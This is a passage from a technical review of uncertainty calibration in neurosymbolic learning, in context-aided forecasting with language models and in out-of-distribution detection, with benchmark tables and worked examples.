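Labelling the concepts is the most reliable remedy, and it may not take many labels. In *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, one labelled image per digit is enough to resolve the ambiguity in a handwritten-digit task.

Shortcuts can also remove the advantage of adding logic. *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* (2025) found that neurosymbolic models routinely took shortcuts in one image task. Their accuracy was almost the same as plain neural networks', and their calibration was similar.

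### BEARS

Marconato and colleagues accepted that some shortcuts are unavoidable and tried to make networks less confident about the concepts involved. Their method, BEARS, trains an ensemble of networks one at a time, rewarding each for predicting the labels well and for interpreting the concepts differently from the average of the networks before it. If one network classifies both red lights and pedestrians as "red light", and another classifies both as "pedestrian", averaging their outputs gives each concept a probability of 50%. Both networks recognise green lights, so confidence in that concept stays high.

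In the MNIST-Half test, a network receives two handwritten digits from 0 to 4, with only their sum as a label. The training data contain 0+0, 0+1, 2+3 and 2+4. A network that reads 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3 gets all four sums right. Given 3+4, which is not in the training data, it would read 2+3 and answer 5 instead of 7.

Marconato and colleagues applied BEARS to DeepProbLog, a system that uses probabilistic logic to compute labels (here, sums) from concepts (here, digits). Without BEARS, DeepProbLog got nearly all the sums right but identified only about 43% of the digits correctly. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.02 for the sums and 0.69 for the digits, so its confidence in a sum did not indicate whether it had identified the digits correctly.

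BEARS reduced the concept ECE to 0.37 on familiar sums, and from 0.87 to 0.38 on unfamiliar ones. An ordinary ensemble, whose members aren't rewarded for interpreting concepts differently, reached only 0.64 and 0.77. BEARS had a similar effect on a network trained with semantic loss, but it raised the ECE of DeepProbLog's familiar sums from 0.02 to 0.09.

On BDD-OIA, a collection of real dashcam images with rules for safe driving, BEARS reduced the ECE for all concepts jointly from 0.84 to 0.58. For the concepts that determine whether the car should drive forward or stop, ECE fell from 0.75 to 0.14. A joint ECE of 0.58 is still far too high to rely on the stated probabilities.

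Uncertainty estimates that better identify which concepts may be wrong can also reduce labelling work. In a task with coloured shapes, Marconato and colleagues requested labels for the objects whose concepts were most uncertain. With BEARS, 50 requests raised concept accuracy above 90%. Accuracy levelled off at about 75% when they chose objects at random or by the original system's uncertainty. BEARS trains several networks, typically 5 to 10, and training time grows with their number.

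### The independence argument

Most neurosymbolic systems calculate a separate probability for each concept and multiply them to keep the computation manageable. Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, argue that this prevents a network from representing uncertainty correctly.

Suppose an image labelled "stop" contains either a red light or a pedestrian, and the network can't distinguish them. It should assign 50% to "only a red light" and 50% to "only a pedestrian". A network that treats the two concepts as independent can assign 50% to each, but multiplying these probabilities also gives 25% to "neither". The probability of "stop" falls to 75%, and the training loss is 0.29 nats. If the network instead assigns 100% to a red light, the loss is zero even when the image shows a pedestrian, so training favours a confident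 answer that may be wrong over an accurate expression of uncertainty.

Van Krieken and colleagues proved more generally that a network with independent concepts reaches the lowest possible semantic loss only if it is certain about enough concepts to satisfy the rule whatever the others are. Renormalising can restore the doubt in the example, where deleting "neither" leaves three combinations with a probability of a third each. But they argue that this doesn't help a network trained to minimise semantic loss, because training has already pushed its probabilities towards certainty.

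Faronius and Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, blamed the overconfidence on incomplete training instead. The 2024 experiments used a traffic light whose red and green lamps must never be on together, and trained networks only to obey this rule. Faronius and Dos Martires represented each lamp by a handwritten digit, 1 for on and 0 for off, and included examples labelled as breaking the rule. Networks with independent concepts then learned to recognise each lamp almost perfectly. Without these examples, the networks classified both lamps as off in every image.

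They also tested a network with one output for each of the four combinations, which needs no independence assumption. It did worse because whichever permitted combination started with the highest probability tended to dominate. They point out that languages such as DeepProbLog can represent any distribution over concepts if the programmer adds auxiliary variables.

Van Krieken and colleagues replied in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025) that this traffic-light task contains no shortcut. An example that breaks the rule must have both lamps on, so it shows the network what "on" looks like. They chose another task, XOR, in which the label records only whether two digits, each 0 or 1, are different. Swapping all the zeros and ones leaves every label correct. In 20 training runs, networks with independent concepts always learned the labels, but in 11 of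 those runs they learned the digits swapped. Van Krieken and colleagues agree that auxiliary variables remove the limitation but say that standard tests use fixed programs without them.

They then compared network designs and training losses on both tasks. The even-spread loss pulls the network towards equal probabilities for all combinations that fit the label. Every version listed here predicted at least 99.7% of the labels correctly:

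| Network and training loss | Traffic light: concept accuracy | Traffic light: concept ECE | XOR: concept accuracy | XOR: concept ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent concepts, semantic loss | 99.9% | 0.002 | 45.0% | 0.550 |
| One output per combination, semantic loss | 69.3% | 0.297 | 53.6% | 0.450 |
| One output per combination, even-spread loss | 75.7% | 0.008 | 45.6% | 0.066 |
| One concept after another, semantic loss | 99.9% | 0.001 | 45.0% | 0.550 |
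| One concept after another, even-spread loss | 88.8% | 0.150 | 51.0% | 0.102 |

Assuming independent concepts led to severe overconfidence on XOR, which supports van Krieken and colleagues. But more flexible networks that dropped this assumption were just as overconfident, or nearly so, when trained with semantic loss. The even-spread loss corrected the overconfidence but reduced concept accuracy or calibration on the traffic light when the network predicted one concept after another. An engineer would therefore need to know in advance whether a task contains a shortcut.

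Marra and colleagues treat independence as a modelling choice rather than a requirement of neurosymbolic AI, and list several methods that model concepts jointly.

### Neurosymbolic diffusion models

Van Krieken and colleagues' *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (2025) keeps the convenience of independent predictions but applies them in steps. The model starts with all concepts hidden and reveals them gradually, and each new prediction depends on those already revealed. In the "stop" example, it might first predict a red light with 50% probability. If it predicts a red light, it then predicts no pedestrian; otherwise, it predicts a pedestrian. Over many samples, each explanation comes up half the time, and the action is always "stop". Training includes a term that encourages the model to cover all the explanations that fit a label.

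These are the results on MNIST-Half, where the unfamiliar sums combine known digits in new pairs:

| Measure | DeepProbLog | DeepProbLog with BEARS | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept accuracy, familiar sums | 43% | 43% | 71% |
| Concept accuracy, unfamiliar sums | 39% | 39% | 62% |
| Correct answers, unfamiliar sums | 6% | 6% | 28% |
| Concept ECE, familiar sums | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
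| Concept ECE, unfamiliar sums | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.11 |

BEARS made the system less confident but no more accurate, while the diffusion model improved both its accuracy and its calibration. With the diffusion model, the system still got most unfamiliar sums wrong, but its probabilities for the digits were much better calibrated. This diffusion model needs the rule written as a circuit. A version without a circuit had a concept ECE of 0.38 on familiar sums and 0.33 on unfamiliar ones, about the same as BEARS.

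In a harder task with all ten digits, the diffusion model answered almost none of the unfamiliar sums correctly, although its concept ECE was again 0.11. (Van Krieken and colleagues report the same value and margin of error for both tasks, so one may be a copying error.) On the real driving images, BEARS was slightly better calibrated, with a concept ECE of 0.16 against 0.19 for the diffusion model and 0.39 for DeepProbLog. That comparison did not include unfamiliar driving conditions.

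*Moose* (Mashkova, Mohammedsaleh and colleagues, 2026) confirms that the two methods have different strengths. It applied both to tasks with ontologies, which are formal descriptions of how categories relate. BEARS was more accurate, but the diffusion method was better calibrated where the rules left the concepts ambiguous. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) derives a formula for the ideal answer in such cases. That answer spreads probability equally over all the concept combinations that the data cannot tell apart.

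In *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, Song and Hoehndorf (2026) keep the concepts independent and add further rules during training, so that shortcuts that break those rules score worse. They report gains only where the added rules resolve an ambiguity left by the labels. The rule about red and green signals would do this, but a rule that treats red lights and pedestrians alike would not.

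### When reality breaks the rule

A rule about a system's own actions can hold by design, since the layer that enforces it decides what the system does. A rule or plan that describes someone else's behaviour is only a forecast. Suppose 1 driver in 200 runs a red light. A hard rule that drivers stop at red lights gives stopping a probability of 100%. Its calibration error is only 0.005, but its NLL becomes infinite the first time a driver doesn't stop. A forecast of 99.5% would have an average NLL of 0.03 nats.

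A hard rule can also make a network confident in a wrong answer even when the evidence is correct. Suppose a faulty signal shows red and green together, and the network correctly gives red a probability of 99% and green 90%. Treating the two as independent gives "both on" a probability of 89% and "only red" 10%. A rule that both are never on sets the probability of the true state to zero, and renormalising raises "only red" to 91%. If the rule instead made "both on" 20 times less likely, that state would still have a probability of 29% after renormalising.

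Song and Hoehndorf proved that a single wrong hard rule can have this effect in training too. If the rule excludes a state that actually occurs, the KL divergence from the correct distribution is infinite, and the network receives no corrective signal. With soft rules, an error changes the log-probability of any state by at most $2\beta\varepsilon$, where $\beta$ here is the overall strength of the rules and $\varepsilon$ is the largest change in any state's total penalty.

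Renormalising also hides a useful warning. In the faulty-signal example, the outcomes that obey the rule had a total probability of only 11% before the deletion. A system could report this total alongside its answer. A low value means that the network's output conflicts with the rule, though it doesn't show which of them is wrong.

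## Context supplied in words to language models

A language model can take knowledge as an ordinary sentence, such as "the cash machine will be closed next week", whereas a logical constraint needs an engineer to write the same knowledge as a formula. True and relevant text usually makes large models' forecasts much more accurate. It is less clear whether it also makes the models' stated uncertainty more trustworthy, because most studies use scores that mix calibration with accuracy.

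### From sentences and numbers to a distribution

A language model predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or a few digits. To get a forecast, researchers put the past values and the text into a prompt and let the model continue with numbers. (Engineers can also ask a language model to write a prior for an ordinary regression.)

*Context is Key* (Williams, Ashok and colleagues, 2025) proposed the simplest method, direct prompting, as a baseline. The model writes a value for every future date in one structured answer. Repeating the request 25 times gives 25 possible futures, and their spread is the uncertainty estimate. This works with commercial models because it needs no access to their internal probabilities. But 25 answers describe rare events poorly. If an event has a 2% chance of appearing in each answer, there is a 60% chance that it appears in none of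 them.

Requeima, Bronskill and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Processes*, read the probabilities from the model itself. The chance that a value lies between 1.0 and 1.1 is the chance that the model writes "1", then a decimal point, then "0":

$$P(1.0 \le y < 1.1) = p(\text{“1”})\;p(\text{“.”} \mid \text{“1”})\;p(\text{“0”} \mid \text{“1.”}) .$$

If these three probabilities are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, the interval's probability is their product, 0.06. Dividing that by the interval's width of 0.1 gives a density of 0.6, which researchers can use to calculate the NLL. Every number in the prompt ends with a marker, because otherwise the probability of "12" would include the probabilities of 120 and 1,200.

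A language model can forecast several days separately, or each predicted value can be added to the prompt before the model predicts the next. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a cash machine will be closed for a whole week. Separate forecasts can give each day a 50% chance of zero withdrawals, but multiplying them gives only a 0.8% chance of seven zeros in a row. Adding the predicted values to the prompt lets each day's forecast depend on the earlier ones. Requeima and colleagues found that this improved the predictions, although the probabilities then depend on the order in which the model predicts the days.

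Neither method has a setting for how reliable the text is. In a Kalman filter, an engineer specifies the reliability of a road measurement by giving it a variance, whereas a language model weighs a sentence according to what it learned in training and whatever the prompt says about the source.

Requeima and colleagues showed that text can change a forecast. They gave Llama-3-70B the same two data points each time and changed only the description. When the prompt described the series as January temperatures in Montreal, the model put about half of its probability below zero. When the prompt described a share price that falls to zero on day 30, the forecasts fell to zero on that day. For monthly rainfall in San Diego, the model reproduced the seasonal pattern, but its median stayed too close to the two supplied points.

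In another test, a model predicted American house prices from ten examples. Adding unlabelled figures for income, population and living space did not improve its predictions, but adding the same figures with labels did. The labels identified what each number measured, which the model could not have learned from ten examples.

Requeima and colleagues describe the method's uncertainty as well calibrated. Their main evidence is that the method had a lower negative log-likelihood than a Gaussian process on 10 of 12 artificial functions. That comparison used only numbers, so it doesn't show how descriptive text affects calibration.

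### Context is Key

Williams and colleagues' benchmark has 71 forecasting tasks, based mostly on real data from seven fields, including traffic, energy and retail. They wrote the text for each task by hand and, where necessary, edited the data to match it. In one task, the text states that a cash machine will be out of service for a future period, and the true series has zero withdrawals then. In another, the machine was closed for 7 days in every 14 in the past, and the text states that there will be no more closures. A forecaster given only the numbers will almost certainly repeat the zeros.

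The score builds on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares a whole forecast distribution with the outcome $y$:

$$\text{CRPS} = \mathbb{E}|X - y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|X - X'| ,$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast. Lower is better, and for a forecast of a single value the score equals the absolute error. The benchmark's version gives extra weight to the time steps $I$ that the text affects:

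$$\text{RCRPS} = \alpha\left[\frac{1}{2|I|}\sum_{i \in I}\text{CRPS}_i + \frac{1}{2|\bar I|}\sum_{i \in \bar I}\text{CRPS}_i + \beta\,\text{CRPS}(v, 0)\right].$$

Here $\bar I$ contains the other time steps, and $\alpha$ puts tasks with different units on a common scale. The quantity $v$ measures how far the forecast breaks any stated limits, and $\beta$ is 10, so violations carry a heavy penalty. If the text affects every step, all steps have equal weight.

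Suppose a machine closes for one week of a four-week forecast. A forecaster predicts 20 withdrawals every day and is exactly right on the days the machine is open. The forecaster's ordinary average error is 5, but the first two terms of the new score add up to 10 because the closed week counts for half.

Williams and colleagues distinguish five kinds of context, and a task can contain several. These are the scores of Llama-3.1-405B, the best model on average:

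| Kind of context | Example | Without text | With text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant facts | The series shows withdrawals from a cash machine in England | 0.527 | 0.174 |
| History before the data begin | June is usually the busiest month for field fires | 0.713 | 0.146 |
| Future events or limits | Traffic values will stay between 7.06 and 11.88 | 0.392 | 0.075 |
| Related variables | A heatwave will last about three hours | 0.320 | 0.164 |
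| Causes | A fan's speed rises in proportion to its load | 0.587 | 0.398 |

The text helped least on tasks with causal information. It made GPT-4o's forecasts for those tasks worse, raising the score from 0.504 to 0.858 (lower is better).

Over all tasks, the comparison looks like this:

| Forecaster | Without text | With text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B, direct prompting | 0.473 | 0.159 |
| GPT-4o, direct prompting | 0.441 | 0.274 |
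| Qwen-2.5-0.5B, direct prompting | 0.305 | 0.463 |
| Llama-3-70B, LLM Processes | 0.311 | 0.236 |
| Llama-3-70B trained to follow instructions, LLM Processes | 0.378 | 0.539 |
| Chronos-Large, a forecasting model that reads only numbers | 0.326 | – |

Adding text cut the error score of Llama-3.1-405B by two thirds, but its forecasts were poor without text. With text, its score was about half that of Chronos-Large. A small model and one of the instruction-trained models did worse when given true, relevant text.

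Occasional extreme errors caused some of the damage. Williams and colleagues call a forecast a significant failure if it misses by at least five times the range of the true values, and they cap its score at 5. GPT-4o ranked best on average across the tasks, but its mean score was slightly worse than that of Mixtral-8x7B with LLM Processes (0.274 against 0.262) because it failed badly on a few tasks, including one whose text contained numbers in scientific notation. If all 71 tasks counted equally, a score of 5 on a single task would add 0.07 to the average, and without the cap it could add far more. These failures matter more than the average to someone who relies on the stated uncertainty, because a range that misses by that much gives no useful warning.

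### Newer models

Ashok, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Naïve Prompting*, repeated the benchmark with more recent models. They also tried a method in which the language model corrects a forecast from a numerical model instead of starting from nothing. The last column shows the better of two versions of this method:

| Model | Without text | With text | With text, correcting Chronos-Large |
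|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.504 | 0.271 | 0.167 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.509 | 0.114 | 0.110 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.457 | 0.108 | 0.110 |
| Chronos-Large alone | 0.492 | – | – |

These figures are not comparable with the earlier ones. Chronos-Large, for example, scored 0.326 in the original study. Without text, the three language models forecast about as well as Chronos-Large, so most of their advantage comes from the text. Correcting an existing forecast helped GPT-5.2 a lot and made little difference to the other two.

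Ashok and colleagues also asked each model to explain how the text should change the forecast before making it. Three language models compared the explanations with reference answers that people had checked. The best models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave a correct explanation and improved the affected part of the forecast by at least 50% in 75% of tasks. But even large models sometimes explained the effect correctly and then failed to apply it. In the cash-machine task, such a model would explain that the past closures are irrelevant but still predict more zeros. A sensible explanation is therefore weak evidence that the probabilities reflect the text.

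Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *World2TS*, tested GPT-5.6, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and a forecasting agent on real events that an AI agent had found on the web and people had reviewed. They used one time series from each of six fields. Adding descriptions of the series and of past events reduced the error in 49 of 54 comparisons, which applied three error measures to the same 18 pairs of system and field. Mean absolute error fell for 16 of the 18 pairs.

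The gains were smaller than on the hand-written tasks. GPT-5.6's mean absolute error fell by 4% to 20%, depending on the field, whereas text had cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on Context is Key by 78%. The measures differ, but we would expect a gap in this direction from the information argument. The events in *World2TS* had already happened, so the recent numbers often reflected them, while the hand-written text describes information missing from the numbers. Some of the gain may come from the descriptions of the series rather than the events, because the models received both.

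Results for single cases varied far more. One health series came with text about an agency's switch from daily to weekly reporting. With that text, the model predicted the next weekly spike, and its error fell by 96.7%. In an energy series, a report of storm damage accounted for an earlier drop in demand. The report was plausible, but the model overestimated how long the power cuts would last, and its error rose by 93.1%. Liu and colleagues measured only the error of single-value forecasts, so their results don't show whether the model was less certain in the second case.

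### Text that misleads a forecast

Context is Key can't show how wrong context affects forecasts. Williams and colleagues included only relevant context, which they define as context that does not make the expected forecast worse, and they made the data agree with the text. A model that treats every sentence as true has an advantage on such a benchmark, but it would be misled by an announcement that somebody later withdrew.

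Zheng, Marcotte and colleagues (2026) provide some of the missing evidence in *Overcoming the Modality Gap in Context-Aided Forecasting*. They showed a language model the past and future values of many real time series and had it write a plausible scenario for each. They then had GPT-5.2 forecast each series with and without the scenario. They put the cases where the scenario improved the forecast in an accepted set and the rest in a rejected set.

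On the rejected set, text made the forecasts worse, even though its author had seen the outcomes. For GPT-5.2, this follows from how the set was defined, but other models' forecasts also got worse. Larger models gained more from text on the accepted set and lost more on the rejected set.

Zheng and colleagues also gave models text that belonged to a different case. One of them was DoubleCast, their extension of the Chronos model that can read text. They split the accepted cases into those that Chronos found hard and those it found easy. The CRPS values were:

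| Forecaster | Hard cases | Easy cases |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos, numbers only | 0.304 | 0.247 |
| DoubleCast, correct text | 0.251 | 0.204 |
| DoubleCast, no text | 0.306 | 0.227 |
| DoubleCast, text from another case | 0.314 | 0.256 |

With the wrong text, DoubleCast did slightly worse than Chronos, which can't read text. The wrong text did more harm in the easy cases, probably because the numbers alone had supported a good forecast there. Another model, Aurora, lost only 9% when the texts were shuffled, compared with 27% for DoubleCast. This isn't necessarily a sign of better judgement, because in *Dr-CiK* (2026) Aurora was largely insensitive to text even when the text was good.

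### Better scores with worse calibration

Ashok and colleagues describe a lower CRPS as a sign of better calibration. But CRPS also rewards accuracy and sharpness, and a large gain in accuracy can hide a loss of calibration. Suppose a forecaster without text makes normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 and reports that figure correctly. Text then halves its errors, but it reports a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1:

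| Forecast | Actual standard deviation | Reported standard deviation | Coverage of 90% intervals | CRPS | NLL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without text | 2 | 2 | 90% | 1.13 | 2.11 |
| With text, overconfident | 1 | 0.5 | 59% | 0.61 | 2.23 |
| With text, calibrated | 1 | 1 | 90% | 0.56 | 1.42 |

The overconfident forecaster's CRPS improves by 46%, but its 90% intervals miss the outcome four times as often as before, and its NLL gets slightly worse. The published improvements on Context is Key could therefore come with better calibration, unchanged calibration or considerable overconfidence. Each model's 25 sampled forecasts would be enough to estimate coverage roughly.

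Ram, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *TSFM Meets LLM*, use the spread of such repeated forecasts as a signal of confidence. A language model reads the text and forecasts several times. The software divides the variance of these forecasts at each time step by the variance of the past data:

$$c_t = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{repeated forecasts at time } t)}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{past values})} .$$

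Ram and colleagues' method passes the median of a language model's repeated forecasts to Chronos-2, a numerical forecasting model, along with $c_t$, which is low when those forecasts agree. Chronos-2 learns when to rely on the language model. Ram and colleagues report errors up to 12% lower than those of leading numerical and language models.

Agreement among repeated forecasts shows that the model reads the text consistently, but the text may still be false. If a false report said that a cash machine would be closed all week, every repeated forecast would probably be zero, and $c_t$ would indicate maximum confidence. Training cases with misleading text could make Chronos-2 somewhat more cautious, but it could not identify the false reports from $c_t$ alone.

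### More examples in the prompt

The clearest measurements of calibration come from classification. Before the comment they want to classify, many users add solved examples to the prompt, such as several online comments labelled "toxic" or "not toxic". This is called in-context learning, because the model adapts to the task without changing its weights. The examples are more like training data than like a map or a rule, but they reach the model in the same way as other text.

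Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, found that accuracy usually rose with the number of in-context examples, while expected calibration error (ECE) changed erratically. On Wikitoxic, a set of toxic and harmless comments, ECE still fluctuated at the largest numbers of examples. On When2Call, which tests a model's ability to decide when to use a software tool, ECE rose while accuracy stayed stable. Dhar and colleagues explain that a small set of examples shifts the model's confidence in ways that do not follow its accuracy. For instance, if most of the example comments are toxic, the model may become too likely to label the next one toxic.

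Their remedy uses the examples in the prompt as a small test set. As the model reads the prompt, it predicts each example's label before reading that label. If it was 90% confident on ten examples but got only six right, its next 90% estimate should be trusted less. A small separate network, CalibFormer, estimates the chance that the final answer is correct. At each step, it receives the model's two highest class probabilities, whether the model's previous prediction was right, and how much probability the model had given to the correct label.

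Dhar and colleagues trained this network once, on ten tasks and three models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b). They tested it on eight other tasks, including answering medical questions and choosing software tools, with four other models: Phi-4-mini, Gemma-4-E4B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The network reduced the average ECE by 41% to 73%. With examples chosen for similarity to the question, Phi-4-mini's ECE fell from 18.3% to 6.1%. With randomly chosen examples, Gemini 2.5 Flash's ECE fell from 12.2% to 4.5%.

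The prompt contained the information needed for good calibration, but the models' own probabilities did not reflect it. The method needs examples with known answers, and a model's record on those examples is less informative about a question unlike any of them. The method would not work directly for a single statement such as a weather report, because the model would have no answers to check its predictions against.

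### Distracting and false text

In *CaliDist*, Jawad and Caragea (2026) add misleading text and use the model's reaction to correct its confidence. They record the model's answer to a classification question, then repeat the question with distractions that point to each of the other labels. A distraction can be a false appeal to authority (such as a claim that Wikipedia gives a different answer), a question about whether a different answer might be right, or a misleading sentence inserted into the material itself.

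For $k$ distracted prompts, with original answer $\hat y$ and confidence $p$, they calculate

$$\mu = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}[\tilde y_j \ne \hat y]\;p_j, \qquad \delta = \Bigl|\,p - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} p_j\Bigr| ,$$

where $\tilde y_j$ and $p_j$ are the model's answer and confidence with distraction $j$. The first quantity measures how often, and how confidently, the model changes its answer. The second measures how far its average confidence moves. Answers with $\mu$ below 0.2 were right more than 80–90% of the time in many of the tests, and accuracy fell sharply as $\mu$ rose.

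The test's design may explain part of this link. The distractions cover every label the model did not choose, so when its original answer is wrong, some of them suggest the correct label and give the model a good reason to change its answer.

Jawad and Caragea combine the two quantities into a reliability score,

$$\lambda = \frac{1-\mu}{\delta + 10^{-10}} ,$$

and use a small set of labelled questions to convert it into a factor between 0 and 1, which multiplies the original confidence. Across seven benchmarks and six language models, the method cut the average ECE from 23% to 7%. It can only lower confidence, so it can't help a model that is underconfident.

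The formula can also wrongly reward a model that changes its answers, if its average confidence stays the same. Suppose a model starts with 90% confidence, and every distraction makes it change its answer, each time with 90% confidence. Then $\mu$ is 0.9 and $\delta$ is zero, so the score is about a billion. A model that never changes its answer, but whose average confidence drops to 88%, scores only 50. This could matter for models that state their confidence in round numbers, because their average may not change at all. The low average ECE suggests that such cases did little harm in these tests.

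The method improves confidence in answers to clean questions. Correcting confidence when a system's own source is false is a different problem, and the right response depends on how reliable the source is. Suppose a model assigns 70% probability to its answer to a yes-or-no question, then retrieves a document that supports the opposite answer. If such documents are right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated to the model's, the model should switch to the document's answer with 63% confidence. If they are right half the time, it should keep its own answer at 70%. Switching with 90% confidence would be justified only if such documents were right about 95% of the time.

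Retrieved text is often less useful than the text that benchmark designers write. *Dr-CiK* had an AI agent search for the information a forecast needed, instead of supplying it. The evidence the agent found closed only part of the gap between forecasting with no text and forecasting with the original text. The benchmark measures point errors and CRPS, which can't show whether the forecasters were suitably less certain when the search had gone badly. Researchers could check this by grouping the cases by whether the retrieved text was helpful, irrelevant or false, and calculating coverage for each group. Opposite errors can cancel in the overall figure, as in the lorry example.

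## Using context to recognise unfamiliar inputs

Besides improving forecasts, context can help a system detect that an input is unlike its training data, so that a human or another system can take over. Context reveals a familiar object in an unusual place and corrects for changes in how often objects appear, but it can hide a new kind of object. Bayesian neural networks are not a dependable substitute for context, because their uncertainty far from the training data depends on the prior.

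### Boats, lorries and a seaplane

Suppose a network can recognise only boats and lorries, and trained on equal numbers of each. If $\pi(y)$ is the share of class $y$ in the training data and $\pi'(y)$ its share in the place where the system now works, Bayes' rule gives the corrected probability:

$$p'(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\,\pi'(y)/\pi(y)}{\sum_{k} p(k \mid x)\,\pi'(k)/\pi(k)} .$$

| What is unfamiliar | Example | "Boat", from the image alone | Share of boats in that place | "Boat", with context |
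|---|---|---|---|---|
| The frequencies | A blurred boat in a harbour | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| The place | A clear picture of a boat on a motorway | 99% | 0.1% | 9% |
| The object | A seaplane in a harbour | 50% | 90% | 90% |

For the blurred boat, context corrects the base rate, as the area label did in the lorry example. This correction is valid as long as boats and lorries look the same as they did in training. A detector that examined one image at a time would miss the change in base rate, because each image looks ordinary.

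On the motorway, the network alone gives a 99% probability of a boat, with no sign that anything is odd. Context lowers this to 9%, because for every real boat on a trailer there are about ten lorries that look just as much like a boat. The label "lorry" may still be wrong, but the gap between the two figures shows that the image doesn't fit the place, and software can use it to request a second look.

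The seaplane fits both classes equally badly. The network gives each class 50%, which at least indicates doubt, but taking the harbour into account turns this into a confident wrong answer. The calculation is the same as for the blurred boat, and it can't distinguish the two cases because it divides all the probability between boats and lorries.

A class for "something else" would help a classifier recognise unfamiliar inputs. In *Unified uncertainty calibration*, Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz (2023) give the example of a network trained on cows and camels that receives a picture of a screwdriver. Most systems compute a separate unfamiliarity score and reject the image if the score exceeds a threshold, often one that 95% of familiar images stay below. Otherwise, they classify the image as if it were certainly a cow or a camel. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz argue that these all-or-nothing decisions are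 miscalibrated. Their method relabels the 5% of held-out familiar images with the highest scores as "something else" and learns to convert the score into a probability for that class. It did better than the threshold rule on a range of image benchmarks.

With this extra class, a model that uses context can still recognise the seaplane as unfamiliar. Suppose that 89% of objects in the harbour are boats, 10% are lorries and 1% are something else, and that the image is 100 times as likely for "something else" as for either known class. The probability of "something else" is then 50%, and "boat" falls to 45%. The factor of 100 is hard to estimate without examples of unknown objects. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz instead use odd-looking images of familiar objects, but an unknown object, such as a screwdriver, may look odd in a different way from a blurry image of a familiar one, such as a cow.

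### Bayesian neural networks far from their data

A Bayesian neural network could recognise unfamiliar inputs without any stated context if the weight settings it averages over agreed on familiar inputs and disagreed on unfamiliar ones. Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe questioned whether this holds in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (2021). In *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, D'Angelo and Henning (2021) argued at greater length that the prior determines whether the settings disagree.

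Their simplest example is a prior that allows only two functions, $g$ and $h$, which differ everywhere. Enough data from a small range of inputs will rule out $h$. Only $g$ then remains, so the epistemic uncertainty is zero everywhere, including at inputs a thousand times larger than any in training. The Bayesian calculation is correct, but it doesn't flag those inputs as unfamiliar.

Real networks allow far more functions, so D'Angelo and Henning also studied networks with infinitely wide layers. With a suitable prior on the weights, these are equivalent to Gaussian processes, and for regression researchers can compute the posterior exactly. Any failure must therefore come from the prior, not from an approximation. The variance at a new input $x_*$ is

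$$\sigma^2(x_*) = k(x_*, x_*) - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \beta_i(x_*)\,k(x_*, x_i) ,$$

where $k$ is the kernel, the $x_i$ are the training inputs and the $\beta_i$ are weights that depend on the data. The first term is the variance before training, and the sum is the reduction due to the data.

With the distance-based kernel that Schlauch and colleagues used in their last layer, the first term is constant and the reduction fades with distance from the training data, as people expect of a Bayesian network. After one noise-free training point, the variance recovers to 63% of its original value at one length scale $\ell$ from that point, and to 98% at two.

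The most common unit, which outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged, leads to a different kernel. With this kernel, the variance before training depends on the input, and D'Angelo and Henning found no clear link between the kernel and distance. In a test with two clusters of data points, the uncertainty indicated less reliably where the data lay. Networks of moderate width gave similar results, while units with a cosine response restored the expected pattern. In a test with handwritten digits, the most uncertain familiar digit had a much higher uncertainty than the least uncertain picture of clothing. These are extreme cases, so they show only that the uncertainties of the two groups overlap.

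Correct prior knowledge can also stop a model's uncertainty from rising on unfamiliar inputs. D'Angelo and Henning fitted repeating data with the distance-based kernel and with a periodic one. The periodic kernel halved the mean squared error on test data, from 0.029 to 0.014, but the uncertainty no longer grew away from the training data. If a model uses a periodic kernel for daily traffic, for example, its uncertainty is the same for 8 a.m. a year from now as for 8 a.m. tomorrow.

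D'Angelo and Henning describe this as a trade-off between prediction and detection. But if the pattern continues, the narrow forecast is justified, because knowing the pattern makes the distant date familiar. The forecast becomes harmful when it is treated as evidence that nothing has changed. An engineer could use the periodic prior to make the forecast and a separate check to detect unfamiliar conditions.

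It is also not easy to write a prior that gives high uncertainty for every unfamiliar input. Methods that fit a weight prior to a desired function prior do so only over a range of inputs that the engineer chooses, so the engineer would have to anticipate the unfamiliar ones.

### Bayesian averaging on corrupted images

Bayesian averaging can also make predictions worse on shifted inputs. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues studied a network that classified small photographs (*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, 2021). On ordinary test images, the Bayesian version was more than 5 percentage points more accurate than a network with a single, conventionally trained set of weights. On heavily pixelated images, its accuracy was 44%, against 69% for the conventional network. The Bayesian version used an accurate, computationally intensive sampling method, so its lower accuracy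 on these images was probably not caused by a crude approximation.

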